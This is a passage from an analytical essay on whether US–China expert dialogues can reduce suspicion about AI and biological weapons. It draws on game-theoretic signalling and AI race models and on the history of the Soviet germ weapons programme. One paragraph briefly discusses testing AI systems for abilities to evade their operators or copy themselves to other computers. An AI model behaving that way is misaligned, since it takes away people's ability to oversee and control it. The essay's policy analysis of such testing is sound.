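With these numbers, a government whose belief is at 0.40 arms, and it still arms after a denial lowers its belief to 0.37. If a successful visit lowers its belief to 0.10, it does not arm. But a denial would take a government that started at 0.35 to about 0.33, just below the threshold for arming, so even weak evidence can matter to a government that is close to changing its policy.

### Why cheap talk can still matter

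A statement may also help two governments coordinate even if making it requires no sacrifice. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) imagine two governments deciding at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows the financial and political drawbacks it would face by building, but not those the other would face. Most governments in this position would prefer that neither side built the weapon, but all dread being the only one without it, and a few would build it whatever the other did.

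The few governments that would build weapons no matter what can start an arms race that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Suppose governments' costs of building are spread evenly from 0 to 1, being the only one armed is worth 0.05, and being the only one unarmed costs 1.2. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.05 always build. Knowing this, governments with costs up to about 0.11 build as a precaution. The share that builds is now about 11%, which leads governments with costs up to 0.17 to build too. The share then rises to 25%, then 34%, and eventually every government builds.

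Baliga and Sjöström then let each government say either "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding. Talking is free and commits nobody to anything, so one might expect every government to say Dove and no one to listen. They found an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no government gains by departing, in which the messages do matter:

- Peaceful governments say Dove. So do the most aggressive ones, who hope to catch the other side unarmed.
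- Governments in between say Hawk. They mainly want to do whatever the other side does, and saying Hawk lets them know what that will be.
- If both say Hawk, neither builds. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build.
- If both say Dove, the peaceful governments hold back and the aggressive ones build.

This works because the governments in between would otherwise have armed as a precaution, frightening more peaceful governments into arming too. Once they say Hawk, a peaceful government that hears Dove knows it isn't dealing with one of them. If governments that would arm regardless are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero.

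Hearing Dove makes a government less worried that its rival will arm out of fear, so talk can prevent an arms race without making either side think better of the other's intentions. The chance that the rival is one of the most aggressive governments rises slightly after it says Dove, because all of those governments say it.

But this works only if aggressive governments are very rare. With the costs above, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives a 43% chance that neither side builds if 5% of governments would always arm, 63% if 1% would, and 85% if 0.1% would. Above about 8%, this equilibrium no longer exists, so it isn't available to a government that sees a 40% chance that its rival will arm whatever happens.

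Peaceful governments also take a risk by believing a Dove, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can remove that risk. One of their examples is the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's. The British knew that Hitler's true strength was hard to judge but trusted him anyway, and he did not intend to keep the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests.

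In another model, however, from *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010), cheap talk can change what governments believe about each other's intentions when a threatened state can respond by arming or finding allies. Because a threat may provoke that response, governments have a reason not to make one carelessly.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013) are more pessimistic in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. In their model, neither government is sure whether current technology favours attack or defence, and each sees slightly different evidence. Each may be certain that the other would return cooperation, but doubt that the other is equally certain about it. These doubts build on one another until neither side cooperates, and in many cases talking doesn't help.

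AI seems closer to this second model. Baliga and Sjöström assume that governments know what a weapon is worth and are unsure only about each other, but neither Washington nor Beijing knows how much military advantage a more capable AI system would bring. If leaders think that whoever builds such a system first will win everything, each will want to race even if the other holds back, and Baliga and Sjöström's result no longer applies.

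Baliga and Sjöström's assumptions fit narrower subjects, such as accidents and terrorism, better. Neither government gains if the other's weapon fires by mistake or a terrorist makes a pathogen, so each has less reason to deceive the other. This is a good reason for dialogues to concentrate on these subjects, as most do. The assumptions fit state biological weapons less clearly. The uncertainty is mostly about what the rival is doing, as Baliga and Sjöström assume, but after the Soviet programme few governments would consider a hidden weapons programme a remote possibility.

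### Signals that cost something

When talk isn't enough, a government can do something that a hostile state would be unwilling to do. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that such actions can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

Some costly signals, including Fearon's examples of building weapons and mobilising troops, would only frighten a nervous rival because they show that a state is ready to fight. To reassure the rival, a government has to give up something useful for aggression. It might cut military spending, invest in mainly defensive equipment, or join an institution that limits what it can do.

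In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested a version of Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players, secretly made each one "benign" or "hostile", and told them how likely their partner was to be benign. Each pair then played two rounds, and both players chose in each round whether to cooperate.

In the second round, benign players earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents if they cheated a partner who cooperated. Hostile players earned 67 cents in the first case and $1 in the second. A player of either type who cooperated but was cheated got nothing, and if neither cooperated, each got 33 cents. The first round used the same payments, scaled to between a fifth and twice their size.

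Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a player's partner is benign. If the first round is worth a fifth as much as the second, a hostile player gains overall by pretending to be friendly, because he gives up only about 7 cents and can expect to gain about 22 cents from cheating a trusting partner later. If the first round is worth four-fifths as much, pretending costs him about 27 cents, which is more than he can expect to gain. A benign player still gains overall by cooperating, because it costs him about 9 cents on average and he expects to gain 22 cents from cooperation later.

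A friendly first move is believable if the stakes are high enough to deter a hostile player but not a benign one. Kydd's theory predicts that such stakes always exist, however little the players trust each other at the start.

The players behaved partly as the theory predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, so cooperation became a more reliable sign that a player was benign. In the second round, pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

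But initial distrust mattered much more than Kydd expected. When players thought their partner was probably hostile, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for cents, and intelligence analysts may behave differently. Still, Yoder and Haynes designed the game to give the theory an easy test, and governments must interpret much less clear signals.

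Kydd has also argued that spirals between two peaceful states probably account for only a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. If so, most governments that are suspicious have good reason to be. Acemoglu and Wolitzky disagree, arguing that when states deal with each other repeatedly and neither can tell how the other saw its last move, a single mistake may start a long conflict, even if mistakes are very rare.

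Little that happens at an unofficial US–China meeting is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a hostile government could easily send people to compare definitions of "autonomy". The other side would learn far more if a government opened a laboratory or let outsiders test an advanced model, but the delegates can't authorise either. They can help work out which steps would be informative and still tolerable.

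The talks on testing military AI show how this might work. In the Green-Land exercise, the country whose weapon killed a pilot could offer only a denial. The participants later discussed standards for investigating such accidents. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither country would likely let the other lead an investigation. A standard would therefore have to convince the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of use until it was fixed. But even years of test records would not show that a country was peaceful, because an aggressive army also wants weapons that work.

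### How information leaves the room

All of this assumes that a government learns what its delegates learned. As Founders Pledge acknowledges, a government's "suspicion" is shorthand for the judgements of thousands of people in intelligence, planning and other offices. A delegate may convince people in one office without influencing those who make the decision.

The most direct way to pass on what was said in a dialogue is for delegates to brief officials. Officials can ask exactly what the Chinese delegate said, whether he was reading from a script and how much he was likely to know. But a briefing depends on delegates having access to officials and remembering the discussion accurately, and those who have given years to a dialogue may be inclined to think it is working. Founders Pledge recommends that organisers tell officials when a claim came without supporting evidence.

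A written readout can reach many more people, including officials who have never met a delegate. But both delegations have to accept the wording of a joint statement, which tends to remove anything surprising. An analyst may learn more from it about what Beijing will let its experts sign than about what China is doing.

Governments can also share information through each other's intelligence services. The former official who expected Chinese intelligence to collect information on the Americans told DefenseScoop, "We actually want to impart information." A report from China's own intelligence service may get more attention in Beijing than an American press release, and it arrives sooner. But the information is no harder to fake than a press release, and the analyst who reads the report will know that the Americans expected their remarks to be reported.

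Analysts can compare reports from several dialogues, but they need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, three independent denials would lower the government's belief from 0.40 to about 0.32. If all three Chinese delegations were following the same instructions, the second and third denials would add no evidence, so the belief should stay at 0.37. It would be more useful for delegates to ask, as Founders Pledge suggests, "how do I know what you say is true?", because the answer may lead to something an analyst can check.

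Delegates also reveal useful information without stating it. An observer can note who attends and who speaks first, and may learn which supposedly independent institutes are close to those in power. When people choose their own seats, the observer may also learn who defers to whom.

These clues can be more informative than prepared statements because a delegation is less likely to have rehearsed them. But a government can choose its delegates for show, and a quiet delegate may just be tired. Founders Pledge includes facial expressions among the clues, and these seem especially easy to misread across languages and cultures. The clues are more useful for judging who has influence and which proposals might be considered, and they can't reveal a secret programme that the delegates don't know about.

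Even a little information can help when a government publishes little. David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, cited by Founders Pledge, says Washington benefits greatly from unofficial nuclear talks with China, even though the Chinese participants typically share much less than the Americans.

A dialogue can also help analysts interpret evidence from elsewhere. Cai's objection to intrusive audits is an example. If China would refuse most inspections on principle, a refusal is weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose 20% of innocent rivals and 5% of guilty ones would grant a visit. A refusal would then raise the government's estimate of the probability that its rival is guilty from 0.40 to 0.44, rather than to 0.60. An analyst who learned of this principle from a dialogue would be less likely to overreact to a refusal, though a guilty government could use the same principle as cover.

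### When a dialogue should raise suspicion

A good dialogue should make a government more suspicious if its rival is hiding a weapons programme or being careless about safety. If the Chinese official who suggested a 75% safety level was serious, the Americans were right to leave more worried. Accurate information isn't always reassuring, so an organiser who wants every meeting to calm people down may be tempted to leave bad news out of the briefing.

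A government can reason correctly from what it knows and still become more suspicious of an innocent rival. In the original example, 40% of innocent rivals refuse a visit, and each refusal raises suspicion to 0.60. The government then has more reason to arm against a country that was no threat. Delegates therefore need to ask for evidence that an innocent government could reasonably provide.

A government may also want accurate information for reasons other than reassurance. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defended the new official AI talks in July 2026 on national security grounds. As Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chu said the talks would give Washington "visibility into where China is going". She warned that without them the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities,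 "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good argument to make in Washington, but it would give Chinese officials who read it another reason to say as little as possible in the talks.

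## Can sharing information make an AI race more dangerous?

Sharing information can make an AI race more dangerous if two rivals discover that they are nearly level, because each may then neglect safety to get ahead. But a government that learns it is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and one that learns it is far behind may stop racing. Which effect is stronger depends on what the rivals share and on how much a small lead is worth.

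### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

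A team gets 1 point for building a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. The table shows the risk of disaster when the stronger team has a capability of 1.6 and its rival is close behind, the risk when that rival is far behind, and the average risk over all possible pairs of teams.

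| What the teams know | Rival at 1.4 | Rival at 0.4 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer risks the more capable it is. In this example, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so the leader chooses 0.8 no matter which team it is racing.

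If both capabilities are public, the leader instead chooses its level of safety based on the gap between them. A rival at 1.4 that takes no precautions scores 1.4, so the leader can add only 0.2 of safety before its own score falls to the same level, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster. Against a rival at 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win. In this example, public knowledge raises the risk of disaster on average, because the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones.

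The result also depends on enmity. If it falls to 0.5, the average risk drops to 19% when each team knows only its own capability and to 23% when both capabilities are public. Public knowledge can even be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share more in these low-enmity races and to guard their knowledge in others. They also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

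### When openness makes a race safer

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but let luck play a part. How much a lead matters depends on what they call "decisiveness". If one state's score is higher by *d* and decisiveness is *m*, its chance of winning is:

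1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*md*))

A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. Cutting safety to gain that lead would therefore achieve little when decisiveness is 1.

The two models agree when decisiveness and enmity are both high. As decisiveness rises without limit, states choose the same safety levels as in Armstrong's model, and public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge. At lower decisiveness, public knowledge is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, in which the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness approaches zero, states take full precautions whatever they know.

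This happens because states that know they are evenly matched have less reason to cut corners when a small lead rarely decides the race. A state that suspects it is behind but doesn't know its rival's strength changes its behaviour much less.

In both models, states are safest when they don't know even their own capability. This finding has little practical use, because no government would agree to remain ignorant of what its own laboratories can do.

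Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own force quickly. By 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union was actually behind, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

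The paper's example of a close public race is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he changed course when the Soviet lead became public, and the United States launched a satellite four months later.

These cases show that both reactions are possible, but they don't test the model well. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the United States responded to the supposed missile gap mainly by building more missiles, whereas the model is about taking fewer precautions.

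More recent work also suggests that secrecy can be dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. A government that overestimates its rival may react the same way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a safe pace.

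It is hard to tell how decisive the race between the United States and China is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as researchers learn what works, as it did during the development of the atomic bomb. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, which may have moved the race closer to the point where openness about capabilities is risky. But their model assumes a single prize, whereas a country that is a few months late with a new AI system may lose very little.

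Another assumption of the basic model is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each invests less in safety, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. This version seems closer to AI, since American and Chinese companies both release powerful systems regardless of which country is ahead.

### Intentions, capabilities and safety methods

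The models give different advice about three kinds of information that a delegate might share.

In both models, lower enmity reduces the risk, whatever the teams know about each other's capabilities. This supports sharing peaceful intentions, provided that the other side believes them. But both models treat enmity as fixed and known, so they don't address whether a state would believe its rival's assurances. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that enmity can be high because the states are old rivals or because the technology may give the winner a large military advantage. A dialogue might ease the old rivalry, but it can't reduce the military advantage.

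Sharing information about capabilities helps if one side is far ahead or the outcome depends mostly on luck. It is dangerous if two bitter rivals are nearly level and a small lead would decide the race. But a government often can't tell how large the gap is until the other side has shared something.

In *Topics for track IIs*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) consider whether dialogues would correct exaggerated fears. They suspect that governments overestimate their rivals more often than they underestimate them, because security agencies tend to assume the worst. A dialogue could correct these overestimates, but it could also make them worse if a delegate hints at an impressive secret project that nobody in the room can check.

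The case for sharing safety methods is stronger. Neither model includes such methods, but adding one to Armstrong's is easy. If a new method halves how much precautions slow each team down, the effect in the example with an enmity of 1 is the same as doubling the range of capabilities. The average risk falls from 42% to 23% if capabilities are public, and from 33% to 8% if they are private. These figures assume that the method makes AI safer without making it more capable, which is often untrue.

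### What proves compliance may expose a weakness

Two governments could avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on limits and checking that both keep to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why this seldom happens. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could let in enough inspectors to make cheating almost impossible to hide. The other obstacle is what else those inspectors would learn.

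In their model, one state might arm and another wants to monitor it. An agreement can hold only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

For example, suppose inspections have to catch at least 70% of violations to deter cheating. If any inspection that catches more than 50% would also show the inspectors where to attack, no level of openness can deter cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

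Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Because Iraq obstructed them, the inspections could never reassure other countries that the programmes had ended.

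Between the world wars, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Wider limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have revealed how weak its forces were.

The trade-off is worst when a weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Much of this applies to AI. The same data centre may serve office workers and an army, and a government may not want foreign inspectors to see who uses it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes another difficulty, which is that states want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones.

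### Checking compute, tests and safeguards

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for work on AI safety that rivals could share at acceptable risk. They considered the risks that joint work might advance AI everywhere, help one rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

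The two countries could discuss how to verify how much computing power, or compute, a developer used to train a model. A method for doing this would probably not make anyone's AI more capable. But inspectors in a data centre could learn which chips it contains, where those chips are vulnerable and how the site is protected.

Bucknall and colleagues mention devices that could carry out checks without knowledge of the chips' design. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A country might still hide a flaw in a jointly designed device to cheat later. Publishing the device's design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

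Even a secure check could affect the race by showing each side how close the other is. A device that reported only whether a training run had stayed below an agreed limit would reveal less than one that reported the run's exact size.

Tests of what a model can do are harder to share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get its best possible performance, and their techniques may be useful to anyone who owns a similar model. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some systems. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack may also contain sensitive information about cyberattacks.

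Guest and Williams therefore distinguish between tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, and tests for abilities that would help an AI system escape human control. They think the second kind is safer to discuss, because a rival would have more trouble turning a system that evades its own operators into a weapon. Discussing it still carries some risk, because research on whether a model can copy itself to another computer could also help people build better AI agents.

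Sharing information about safeguards poses a similar problem. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief. Even disclosing that a safeguard exists can reveal something about a company's models. If a delegate mentions that a Chinese developer has started testing its models for a dangerous ability, the Americans may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to having it. A delegation that talks mostly about AI-designed pathogens may create the same impression.

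Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on general standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own arrangements secret. They think verification methods and written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the easiest areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, although governments may try to shape them to their own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint testing and shared computing facilities harder, but do not advise against them.

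### What experts could discuss safely

Guest and Williams want delegates to avoid revealing how advanced their country's AI is, mainly to protect national security. They consider the fear of a faster race a weaker reason, because the formal models give conflicting results on whether such leaks make a race more dangerous.

Participants could still discuss published research on how an AI disaster might happen, compare their countries' regulations, or share what they have learned about arranging outside audits. They could also look for "red lines" that no developer should cross and ways to keep dangerous AI away from third parties. Guest and Williams consider these topics fairly safe as long as nobody shares unpublished technical details, though they admit that some of the conversations would be more useful with those details.

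A topic that is safe to discuss is of little use if only one side cares about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages to find concerns the two countries share. The documents included laws, standards, company reports and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. The researchers sorted 430 quotations by the risk or policy discussed, and two of the researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each risk or policy.

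| Agreement | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failures in unusual conditions; systems that nobody can explain | Testing, including simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosing information about AI systems; risk assessments; legal liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

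The United States and China agree most on ordinary product safety, where a leak would matter least. They agree less on disclosure, which a dialogue meant to reduce suspicion depends on. On biology, the American documents focus on whether AI makes it easier to build a weapon. A draft Chinese standard mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. One Chinese safety test listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

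Siddiqui and colleagues recommend leaving discussion of national security tests and the theft of model weights to official talks. They suggest that Track 2 participants compare rules for registering powerful models, or discuss how AI could help with safety research.

Their evidence is dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since rescinded. They also did not measure how consistently different researchers sorted the quotations. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both this study and the one by Bucknall and colleagues, worked at the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding topics for its own dialogues.

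### Do safety methods help the other side too?

Critics of cooperation object that a safety method may also make a rival's AI more useful, as training on human ratings does. Guest and Williams add that research into how AI models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

This matters even to someone who cares only about preventing accidents, because in Armstrong's model, helping a rival catch up can raise the risk of disaster. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.6, the risk is 40%. If the leader then shares a method that makes the other team more capable and cuts the gap to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a similar danger. If two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so help that closes the gap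 could lead it to use the technology.

One way to reduce this risk is to share safety methods that add little to a model's abilities. Guest and Williams suggest methods for detecting abnormal behavior, discouraging a system from seeking power, or preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. They concede that many other safety methods will help a rival at least a little, and they don't try to settle how much help is acceptable.

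The leader in a race may also gain from making its rival safer. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of an accidental explosion.

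The leading country might also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for winning are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two countries.

These replies are less convincing for AI-related biological risk, because the most useful tests measure the offensive abilities that Guest and Williams would keep off the agenda. The working group set up by NTI and Concordia AI is studying such tests. Its members can compare who carries them out, how much access the testers get and what happens when a model fails, but sharing the test questions or the techniques for getting a model to answer them is riskier.

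## Why is suspicion about biological weapons so hard to dispel by talking?

Suspicion about biological weapons is hard to dispel by talking because a laboratory that develops them can look much like one that makes vaccines, and no international inspectors have the right to check. Even visitors who see nothing wrong may be in a weapons laboratory whose staff had time to clean up. American, British and Soviet experts had this problem when they toured one another's sites in the early 1990s, and American and Chinese experts have it now, with much less access.

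### Why laboratories reveal so little about intent

Defending a population against biological weapons takes many of the same tools as making them. To test a plague vaccine, scientists may have to grow plague bacteria, infect animals and spray the bacteria into a sealed chamber to see how the disease spreads through the air. A weapons designer would run similar tests. The BWC allows work with dangerous organisms for protective or peaceful purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on why somebody does it.

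A biological weapons programme can also be small. Nuclear inspectors can measure a country's uranium and check whether any is missing, but bacteria multiply, so a laboratory could grow a large stock from one vial and destroy it before inspectors arrived. There are also too many laboratories to watch. According to the Indian defence institute IDSA (2023), some 17,000 institutions published papers on biology in 2022. Partly for this reason, the United States and others doubt that routine inspections would be very useful, though some form of inspection may be technically possible.

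Britain's draft of the BWC included on-site checks, but the version agreed by the United States and the Soviet Union left them out, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. States now have some legal duties, political commitments and voluntary measures, but no system of verification, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

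After the Soviet collapse, diplomats tried to add verification measures to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Their draft provided for visits to randomly chosen sites and quick investigations of suspected weapons work, but the United States pulled out of the talks in 2001 (Klotz, 2019). A newer working group has compliance and verification on its agenda. At one point in its August 2026 session, delegates had marked 90.6% of its draft report in green, according to a daily account by CBW Events (2026), but the chair had set aside some of the harder disputes, including one about the role of consensus. Eight months earlier, the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not adopt even its own programme of work.

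### What the yearly declarations can show

BWC members exchange declarations as a confidence-building measure in place of inspections. They agreed to do this in 1986 and expanded the forms in 1991. Each year a government is supposed to list its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, report unusual outbreaks of disease, and describe any weapons research it has done since 1946.

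Many governments do not file declarations. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. The treaty has 189 members, so about 60% of them filed in 2024. Still, the number has risen almost every year for a decade. The forms have changed little. According to a United Nations transcript of an August 2025 meeting, members last revised them in 2011, when they made minor changes and dropped one form.

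A declaration is useful mainly when an analyst can compare it with other information. If a country lists five high-security laboratories and its scientists publish papers from a sixth, another government can ask why. But nobody checks the declarations, and a government with a secret programme can leave it out or call it defensive, in which case a rival learns little more from the declaration than from a denial.

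According to David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, the form on past programmes is also weak because it asks only about research and development. Readers therefore can't judge how large a programme was or whether the government has got rid of all of it. Kelly argued in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) that nobody could be confident a programme had ended without a full account of what it had done.

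### Did fear drive the Soviet programme?

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stocks in front of reporters. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to use new genetic engineering techniques to make more effective germ weapons. CISSM dates their approval of a huge expansion of the weapons program to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that supposedly made medicines.

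Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge has suggested that more contact between experts might have prevented this, because Soviet officials thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Some of them probably did. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the KGB told weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing and that their country had to keep up. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history Zilinskas wrote with Milton Leitenberg also found that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

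American intelligence had encouraged this belief. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans, passed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. An American scientist who truthfully told Soviet colleagues that the programme was over would have been contradicting his own government's disinformation, and Soviet analysts would probably have believed the secret reports instead.

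Soviet officials also had reasons other than fear of an American programme to want the weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves and wanted political power and money for research.

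He found an ally in Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing germ weapons programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought the programme had achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Smirnov could now answer them by pointing to the prospect of American weapons based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have known that the American programme had ended, but that this knowledge didn't necessarily reach the people making the decision. Soviet military intelligence tended to exaggerate American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons.

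Military planners also had uses in mind for the weapons. One was to spread contagious diseases after a nuclear war, which might kill many of the surviving Americans. Many of the scientists interviewed thought that China, with its much larger population, was a target. The weapons would be especially valuable against countries that did not know about them and had not prepared a defence. For an official who thought this way, proof that the Americans had disarmed could have made the weapons more attractive.

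It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, because the Soviet government's documents on the decision are still secret and the scientists who have spoken about it were not senior enough to know what the leaders discussed. Zilinskas reconstructed much of the reasoning from interviews and what is known about other Soviet weapons. Even if fear was important, a conversation between experts would have had to overcome both the ambitions of a powerful scientist and a general and false intelligence from both countries.

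### What happened when Soviet experts looked

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team to former American biological weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial, and a reporter from the journal *Science* saw no sign that the conversion had impressed the visitors. Moscow had already decided to expand its own programme.

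A better test came in December 1991, when the Americans let a Soviet team visit four sites of its choice. One of the visitors was Ken Alibek, then a senior official at Biopreparat and later the defector on whose account Ruhl relies. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls that he at first thought the Americans were good at hiding evidence. A colleague called the trip "eyewash".

He changed his mind at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, a former germ weapons plant. Dust covered the floor around the old waste tanks, and a notebook there contained entries from 1973. Biologists were now studying how to prevent transplant rejection in a building where workers had once filled bomblets with germs. A Soviet colonel, still suspicious, stopped the team's bus, ran to a water tower and climbed it to check it, while the American escorts tried not to laugh.

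The team wrote a ten-page report. Alibek thought nothing they had seen could be made to look like a weapons programme, but his superior, Yuri Kalinin, and another official attached a summary claiming the visit had proved that one existed. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation that Soviet offensive research continue, and Alibek resigned over this.

This account comes from a memoir by a man who had fallen out with Kalinin, and nobody has published the report. But if Alibek's account is right, direct contact between experts had the effect that supporters of dialogue would hope for, at least on him, and the officials above him reversed the message. Kalinin needed an American programme to justify his own. Meeting the other side earlier might have helped the Soviet officers who already doubted that germ weapons were useful, but it probably would not have stopped the expansion by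 itself.

### What the Trilateral Process revealed

The Soviet team's trip was part of a longer exchange, later known as the Trilateral Process. The exchange began after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them. Documents posted with History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to keep the programme hidden. Gorbachev nevertheless agreed to let American and British experts visit.

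| Date | Visitors | Sites | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Chambers for testing clouds of germs, and smallpox research that officials could not explain |
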